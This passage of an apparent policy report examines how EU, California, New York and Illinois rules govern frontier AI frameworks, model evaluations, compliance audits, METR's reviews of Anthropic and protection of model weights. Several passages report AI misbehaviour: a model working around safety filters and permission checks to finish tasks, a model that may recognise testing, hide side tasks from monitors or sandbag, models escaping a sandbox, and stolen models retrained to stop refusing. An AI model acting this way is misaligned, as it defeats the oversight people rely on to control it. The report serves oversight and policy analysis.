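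*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments and additions across 12 revisions by seven of them. Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each material change. Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30% of these changes. For another 34%, they named the commitment or the general area but not what had changed or in which direction. Zhu counts both groups as "silent" by a strict standard, for a total of 64%.

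For example, Google DeepMind defined one threshold partly by whether a model could substantially accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x". It later removed the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu also found that companies were more likely to say nothing when they weakened a commitment (70%) than when they strengthened one (52%).

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to just under half, so the study does not show that frameworks became weaker overall. The coding also involved judgment. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes and check the results, and no other person coded them independently. When two other Claude models reclassified a sample of 50, the strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the broad finding doesn't depend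 on one model's classifications.

These figures measure companies' habits rather than their compliance with the law. Zhu mostly studied voluntary policies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have designated separate documents for SB 53. Even an unlisted change may be legal, because SB 53 requires a company to justify a material modification but doesn't require it to list what changed. The Code requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed, which a company could arguably satisfy with a few general lines. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, including one completed in June 2026 with 44 material changes. If xAI uses that document as its SB 53 framework, it should have published a justification.

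Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic predicted that the law would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Its own record is mixed. Zhu found that Anthropic was the only developer to publish redlines, which mark every change in the text, and that it did so for five of the seven revisions of its voluntary policy. It published none for the largest revision, which dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has also removed three earlier versions of its legal framework from its website. The current version has a changelog, but outsiders cannot check it against the earlier texts, and SB 53 does not expressly require companies to keep old versions online.

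### What secrecy protects

Publishing every model report in full would let rivals copy training methods and read a company's plans for the next six months. It would also show attackers where the safeguards fail and how the company guards its model weights. Sample answers from a test on biological weapons might themselves be dangerous. These are good reasons for the EU to have developers send such details to a regulator, and for California to allow redactions.

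But without those details, outsiders can check whether a framework covers the ten matters and whether a transparency report is consistent with it, but not whether a test was hard enough or a safeguard works. They may not even know whether the published results describe the model they are using, because a company can retrain a model or change its safety filters without renaming it.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough for outsiders to verify that customers were using the model the company had tested. Independent testers could try to check this themselves, but six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it. One researcher did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence. The study covers only what companies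 make public, so regulators may know more.

Some of the missing information is hardly sensitive. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment. The commitments are already public, so the list would reveal no trade secrets and give attackers almost nothing. A permanent identifier for the exact version a company tested would also be harmless.

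Requiring companies to disclose every later change to a model would be harder to justify, since they adjust their filters often and a detailed log could help people evade those filters. Abraham and Bucknall instead suggest requiring disclosure when a model gains significant capabilities, its behavior drifts far enough, or the company replaces an important component.

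## What tests must be run on the model?

Developers base their safety reports on model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation for a dangerous capability usually gives the model a task that would matter in a real attack and compares the result with a threshold the developer has set.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign on its own. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a refusal would have revealed little about what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. The score fell within the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive. The test appeared to be saturated, with scores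 so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguished between strong models. It also used simulated people as targets, and real people may respond differently.

Anthropic concluded from the weapons tests, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore released the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, which it had found could give a malicious actor significant help.

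### From a list of risks to a decision

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act doesn't specify which tests to use. The European Commission's explanatory *Recital 114* calls for evaluation before a model first goes on the market and allows internal or independent testing.

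The Code turns this into a sequence, which Samwald and colleagues set out in four steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists ways the model could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's four named risks are always on the list. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.
2. **Analyze each risk.** The developer evaluates the model, gathers other evidence such as incident records and expert interviews, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range in percentages and euros.
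3. **Judge whether the risks are acceptable** under the developer's own criteria.
4. **If they are not, add safeguards and start again.**

The other evidence matters because a test score alone doesn't measure risk. A model that explains how to grow a bacterium adds little danger if textbooks already explain it.

The developer must finish the sequence before releasing the model. It must repeat the sequence if something materially undermines the case for safety, such as a serious incident or access to powerful new tools. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, often automated, at points it chooses in advance.

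### What testers need

Appendix 3 of the Code, in the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter, sets the standard for full evaluations. Results must be accurate and reproducible, and must hold outside the test environment. Testers must also bring out the model's abilities (called elicitation) at least as well as the attackers in the relevant scenario could, and must give the model the kinds of tools its users are likely to give it.

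The way testers elicit a model's abilities can greatly change the result. The Future of Life Institute (2025), comparing eight companies' practices, describes weapons-related tests that a model passes if it succeeds in any of five attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would pass 83% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The 83% figure is the relevant one if an attacker can keep trying and can recognize a correct answer.

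| Resource | What the Code calls for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | As appropriate, internal activity, raw output scores, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Refusals hide the model's abilities |
| Information | Intended behavior, system prompt (standing instructions), relevant training data, test sets and past results | Testers mistake memorized answers for skill |
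| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyze tests; at least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Testers can use only ready-made tests |
| Compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | The model runs out of budget before it finishes a task |
| Staff and engineering | Technical and subject expertise, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field; help with fixing bugs | A software fault looks like inability |

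The Code gives the 20 business days as an example of adequate time, so a developer can argue that a simple test needs less. It is also vague about how much access testers should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to make "appropriate" access more concrete. At the lowest level, which might suit a minor update, testers can query the model and read its answers. The middle level, which might suit a significant jump in capability, adds limited access to the model's internals and lets testers retrain it on their own data. The highest level gives full access to the internals, for example when the release decision depends on the results.

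Deeper access helps testers detect rare dangerous answers. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers who can only ask questions have about a 90% chance of never seeing it in 1,000 attempts. If they can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. But these probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design, which gives developers a reason to restrict them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk by letting evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the model on the company's servers.

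### When outsiders must test the model

The Code requires developers to have independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model, and to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. According to CSIS, companies objected that this went beyond the AI Act, which leaves outside testing optional. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text has two exceptions.

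A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full assessment, with its report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not:

- create a materially different risk scenario;
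- score higher than the reference model on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- differ in any other known way that would materially increase the risk.

This exception mostly helps companies that already have a range of models. The developer must understand the reference model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. A start-up releasing its first model has no earlier model of its own to use as a reference, and it would rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model. A model with publicly available weights might work, but the start-up would need a wider safety margin to cover what it doesn't know. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

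The other exception applies when a developer searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators therefore need not stop a small company from releasing a model, but the company may spend four weeks searching and need stronger safeguards. The Code does not specify whether high evaluator fees can justify the exception. Small companies can ask the AI Office for help but may not get it.

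After release, developers must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules on responsible testing, and normally may not delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These protections matter because, as Abraham and Bucknall found, many companies' terms of service could discourage independent testing.

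### The states name no test

The state laws let each large developer choose its tests in its own framework and require it to publish a summary of the results. The developer must then run the tests its framework promises, whether that means a multiple-choice quiz on virology or a laboratory trial with novices. METR infers that Illinois requires developers to do risk assessments, since it requires them to disclose the assessments and their outcomes.

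CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and dropped it before the final vote. Both states now only require large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. Illinois requires a compliance audit, but the auditor does not have to test the model, even though CSIS lists Illinois as a state that kept the outside evaluation requirement.

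### How much can the tests prove?

The EU requires outside testing, but in June 2026 the AI Office was still working out what standards outside evaluators must meet. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be. The AI Office tentatively scheduled the workshop for July 15, less than three weeks before the office gained the power to enforce the rules.

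There may be too few evaluators if the number of covered models grows. The chairs of the Code's safety working groups wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. A team that spends 20 business days testing one model for one risk can complete about 12 evaluations a year. If 15 companies each released two models a year and needed tests for all four named risks, they would need about 10 such teams. A hundred models a year would require more than 30 teams. The real number would depend on how many models qualified for an exception and how much work evaluators could reuse. A team that specializes in pathogens also cannot easily fill in for one that specializes in cyberattacks.

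In practice, evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of Anthropic's 2025 models. In that time, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with existing tests but usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Both examples come from one company and predate the AI Office's power to enforce the rules, so they don't show that developers are breaking the rules now. A longer window can also delay the release, and if the developer keeps changing the model during those four weeks, evaluators may test a different version from the one it releases.

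Even a well-resourced test can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator of Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised this concern about the model's low rates of deception. The Code tells developers to minimize the risk that a model deceives its testers, but that may be getting harder. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Its monitoring found no sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but that is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught it.

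Tests can also miss rare behavior. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model occasionally working around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored outputs, so a test with 1,000 runs would probably miss it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told the Code's signatories in July 2026 that data on how people use a model after release can complement the tests done beforehand. Such data can improve the next assessment, but it arrives too late to prevent the first harm.

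Saturated tests are a different problem because they stop working just as models become more capable. The Code requires a safety margin for weaknesses in an assessment, so a developer should not treat an inconclusive result as a pass. Anthropic's inconclusive test concerned manipulation, for which testing methods are especially unsettled. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that an earlier signatory meeting was still discussing how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios.

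Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols", but the standards are still being developed. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, an international network of evaluators is addressing basic matters such as how to make evaluations comparable and how to improve elicitation. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science, though they still recommended third-party evaluation to make the industry more transparent.

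Both views are reasonable, because tests provide much better evidence of danger than of safety. If a model completes a realistic attack in a sound test, the developer has good reason to add safeguards. If it fails, the cause may be a lack of ability, but it may also be poor elicitation, too little time or deliberate underperformance. Mandatory tests can therefore provide stronger grounds for restricting a model than for releasing it.

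### Does the effort match the risk?

The Code requires some testing of every systemic-risk model in the EU, and the developer must examine all four named risks before release, even if it expects the model to be weak. But it does not need the most advanced methods if a simpler one conclusively rules out a risk. For example, if a model fails basic chemistry questions despite serious efforts to elicit its best performance, its developer has a good argument against paying for a trial with human volunteers. Developers can also reuse earlier assessments that are still valid, and how thoroughly they must test a safeguard depends on how much their case for safety relies on it.

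Large companies already save effort by comparing new models with stronger ones they have assessed. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, compares the model's alignment risk with that of Fable 5, which the company had assessed as very low. This approach is sensible, but a mistake in assessing one model can lead to a mistake in assessing the next. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

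The Code's exception for similarly safe models makes the burden depend partly on what a developer has built before. A start-up whose first model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and is far behind the frontier must look for outside evaluators unless it can find a suitable reference model. A large lab might release a more dangerous model, trained with five times as much compute, without outside evaluation because it has already assessed an even stronger model. The AI Office could reduce this imbalance by publishing detailed assessments of models with public weights for small developers to use as references.

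## Who checks the developer from outside?

An outside compliance auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and its own safety framework require, whereas an external evaluator tests the model itself. Suppose a framework promises that staff will test every new model for its ability to help people make pathogens, and that a vice president will approve the results before release. An auditor would look for the test records and the vice president's signature, and compare their dates with the release date. An evaluator would question the model to see whether it gives such help. If the company's own test was much too easy to pass, the auditor might report full compliance even though the evaluator found the model dangerous.

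Illinois became the first US state to require compliance audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The EU relies on the AI Office's own powers to demand documents and access to models.

### How the Illinois audit works

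The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year. Smaller frontier developers are exempt. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and its duty would begin that April. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may appear long after the duty begins.

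The developer chooses the auditor, and the state neither licenses auditors nor approves the choice. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that has brought in such experts could qualify. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays cannot depend on the results. The law doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the developer clearly count, but a large consulting contract with it might not.

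The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict copying and note-taking, and require confidentiality. These restrictions are understandable for documents that describe how to steal or misuse a model, but an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to compare two long technical documents or defend a finding that the developer disputes.

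The auditor then writes a report, which must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
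- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the law again entitles them only to a redacted version. But the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

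The audit covers only the Act's section on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements, not the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. An auditor would check whether a developer followed the incident procedures in its framework, but would not have to check whether it reported an incident to the state on time.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is accurate for a developer's procedures, but the auditor does not have to verify that any model is safe, so a company with a weak framework can pass every year. The law also does not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations, although a published list of broken commitments would give the attorney general a much better starting point than a watchdog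 group's complaint.

### Why California and New York have no audit

California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act and the July 2025 version of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030 under SB 53. Legislators removed both requirements before the final votes. CSIS describes these two provisions as requirements for outside evaluation, but the auditors' main task would have been to check compliance, as in Illinois.

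Opponents of mandatory audits argue that few firms can do the work and that the profession has no agreed standards. They add that auditors would see valuable secrets and that companies would have to pay for another layer of paperwork. Supporters reply that a company's promise is worth little if no one else can check whether the company kept it. California and New York sided with the opponents and did not require audits.

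OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which helped keep its audit duty in the final text. That text gives developers several reasons to accept an audit. They choose the auditor, control how it handles their documents and can redact what it writes. They also have 18 months after the signing to prepare. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law reserves AI regulation to the state, so developers won't face separate rules in Chicago. Because the duty applies to every large developer, rivals can't save money by avoiding scrutiny. The duty was less of a burden for Anthropic than for most, since METR was already reviewing its risk reports.

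Illinois also lets developers comply with a federal rule instead of the state's own, but only if the federal rule requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent. This condition would preserve the audit requirement if Congress set federal rules and left state laws in place, but not if Congress barred states from requiring audits, as the original FRONTIER Act would have done.

### The auditors in the White House accord

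The federal government has so far relied on promises. The six companies that signed the White House accord have until December 31, 2026, to hire outside auditors who will monitor model safety, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then, they must also announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.

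That job sounds closer to evaluation than to an Illinois audit, but the original September accord was looser. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Anthropic already works with three such organizations, so it may not need to hire anyone new.

Stan reported on December 6 that each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance with the accord by January 31, 2027. The commitments Stan listed do not set qualifications for the auditor, guarantee it access to particular documents or require it to publish anything. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that has not yet examined any of its models. The accord probably could not replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts only a federal law, regulation or guidance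 document that requires audits.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic provide some of the best public evidence of what outsiders can find inside a frontier developer. The reviews were voluntary, not statutory audits. METR mostly examined Anthropic's risk reports and judged whether the evidence supported the company's argument about how much risk its models pose. An Illinois auditor would not have to make that judgment.

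| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR worked from | Did METR agree with Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | AI that automates research | February risk report and some non-public material | Yes, risk very low |
| October | Misalignment, meaning models that pursue unintended goals | Internal version of the August risk report | Yes, as a best guess, risk low |
| November | AI that automates research | Private risk report, internal data and interviews | Yes, risk low |

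The last column shows agreement but leaves out a good deal of criticism. In May, METR (2026) accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's report had not shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about using the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The miscounted answer is a small error, but an outsider could find it only by seeing the underlying responses.

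The October review was harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

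Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access themselves. They worked only from the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its November work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

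The speed of improvement matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it was relying on its expectations for future models.

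METR could also compare Anthropic's private and public accounts. The public version of the August risk report said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

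An Illinois auditor could look for similar gaps, because the audit covers the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the auditor can read the private documents. Anthropic's sentence might well pass, since the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The comparison still shows that checking compliance can involve more than looking for signatures.

### Evidence that outsiders never see

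METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason has some merit for safety as well as business, because a detailed account of how one lab doubled its speed could help others do the same.

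METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

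Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy safety measures that work, and independent scientists could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could also tell a tough evaluator from an overly friendly one, which is hard when an evaluator publishes only a verdict. Illinois requires the audit report to describe the methods and the nature of the information reviewed, but it doesn't require the auditor to publish the evidence.

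### Independence, supply and standards

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that the evaluator METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with people from some labs. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

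METR's record partly answers this objection. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. A captured reviewer would also have been unlikely to publish the October findings. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. A bank regulator can order changes, whereas METR can only publish its opinion, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. A legal duty partly solves this problem, since a developer in Illinois that replaces an auditor it dislikes must still hire another.

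Because the developer can replace its auditor, a firm that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, even though its current fee cannot depend on the results. Auditors of public companies face the same temptation, but in the United States a dedicated oversight board inspects their work. Illinois has created no similar body for AI auditors. The state could assign auditors itself and bill the developers, who must already pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. A milder remedy would be to accredit private verifiers, as ARI has proposed at the federal level.

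The number of qualified auditors is hard to estimate, but METR's work gives a rough idea of how many the companies might need. Its review took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, and dealt mainly with one question at one company. If all six signatories of the accord commissioned reviews this deep on three subjects a year, they would need about 500 person-weeks, or roughly 11 people working full time. That is a small number, but they would need rare skills and few ties to the labs, which are trying to hire the same experts.

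Compliance audits should be easier to staff, because much of the work is checking records. Anthropic already uses the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity organization SecureBio as evaluators, and is talking to several others. Large consulting firms have plenty of staff, but they often have other business with AI companies. Accenture, for example, helps clients adopt Anthropic's models. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Illinois should settle before 2028 whether a commercial partnership breaches its rule on financial interests.

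The lack of standards is a more serious obstacle. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed such standards mainly for financial statements. Cotra thinks talk of verifying safety is premature, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about the risk are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She would rather have investigators generate evidence, as scientists do, than check claims companies have drafted.

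This is a strong objection to certifying models as safe. It applies less to an auditor who only has to establish whether a promised test took place, because that requires no theory of misalignment. But if a framework's promises are vague, even this auditor has little to check. Illinois could ask auditors to list the vague promises, which would take little work and would reflect badly on the companies that made them.

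Cost is a weaker objection to the Illinois audit, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need one. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue.

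## How must model weights be protected?

A developer can pass every test and audit and still lose control of its model if someone copies the weights. Most safeguards work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, where it can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere escapes all of this. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the thief can train it further until it stops refusing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that thieves could then distribute the unrestricted version at scale.

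Using a stolen model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organization RAND (2024), cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief with $10,000 could generate about two billion tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

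### Who would steal them?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes likely thieves, from amateur hackers to governments. It found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both accounts can be right because a leak doesn't have to involve a break-in.

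The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Leading labs seem to take the threat seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. He also quotes the head of the intelligence company Strider, who thinks foreign spies target big technology firms "in the same way" as they target countries.

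RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing or blackmailing an employee, planting a spy among job applicants or breaking into a data center. RAND warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. A company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights to an employee who is allowed to decrypt them.

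Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent distillation, but limiting how much each customer can ask may slow it down. Research methods are harder still to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them.

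### The EU's security goal

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 adds that this protection should last for the model's whole life, "if appropriate", but neither passage defines "adequate".

The Code requires each signatory to determine what security is adequate in two steps. First, the signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, based on what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. These attackers must include outsiders who do not work for a government, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The Code does not name government hackers. But a company that hires former intelligence officers to guard against foreign spies can hardly tell the AI Office that it expects no such attacks, so leading developers probably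 have to plan for them.

The signatory then takes measures to meet the goal. The European Commission's text of the Code lists five groups:

- ordinary company security, such as multi-factor authentication, email filters and prompt software updates;
- protection of the weights themselves, including a register of every copy, encryption and restricted access to data centers;
- limits on which people and programs can use the weights, with a check at least every six months;
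- precautions against insiders, such as background checks and security training;
- tests of the defenses, including simulated attacks, outside reviews where appropriate and a team that responds to alerts.

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its model report. It can also phase measures in as a model becomes more capable during development.

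One listed method limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It relies on frontier models being very large. Copying two terabytes of weights would take a thief about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second but 23 days at a megabyte per second, which would give the security team much longer to notice. Some experts consulted by RAND considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

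The Code also requires signatories to treat the model as a possible insider threat and guard against it copying itself to outside systems or sabotaging their work. They can do this, for example, by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to other systems. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which shows that developers cannot assume a sandbox will contain a model.

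Security can conflict with outside testing, because every evaluator with deep access to a model is another possible source of a leak. The Code therefore requires outside evaluators to have their own security procedures. It also requires background checks for contractors who might be able to read or change unreleased weights. These checks are reasonable, but they take time and may further shrink the small pool of qualified evaluators.

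### What the states require

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (AGORA). The developer must follow the practices it describes. New York and Illinois take the same approach, and none of the three states sets a minimum level of security. Including "modification" is useful because an intruder could do harm without stealing anything, for example by secretly training a model to insert flaws into the code it writes.

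SB 53 does not define "unreleased". The term most naturally covers any weights the public cannot download, including those of a model that customers use through a website. A narrower reading that covers only models not yet on the market would make little sense, since stolen weights are no less dangerous after a model's launch.

Developers write their own promises, so they can also attach conditions to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company that planned to adopt measures based on RAND's report only "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient at certain dangerous tasks. If a large developer put that sentence in its SB 53 framework, it could leave its weights poorly protected until its own tests found such proficiency, and a thief might take the model before then. The EU's Code also lets signatories phase in measures, but they must consider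 the capabilities they expect as well as those they have observed.

### RAND's five levels

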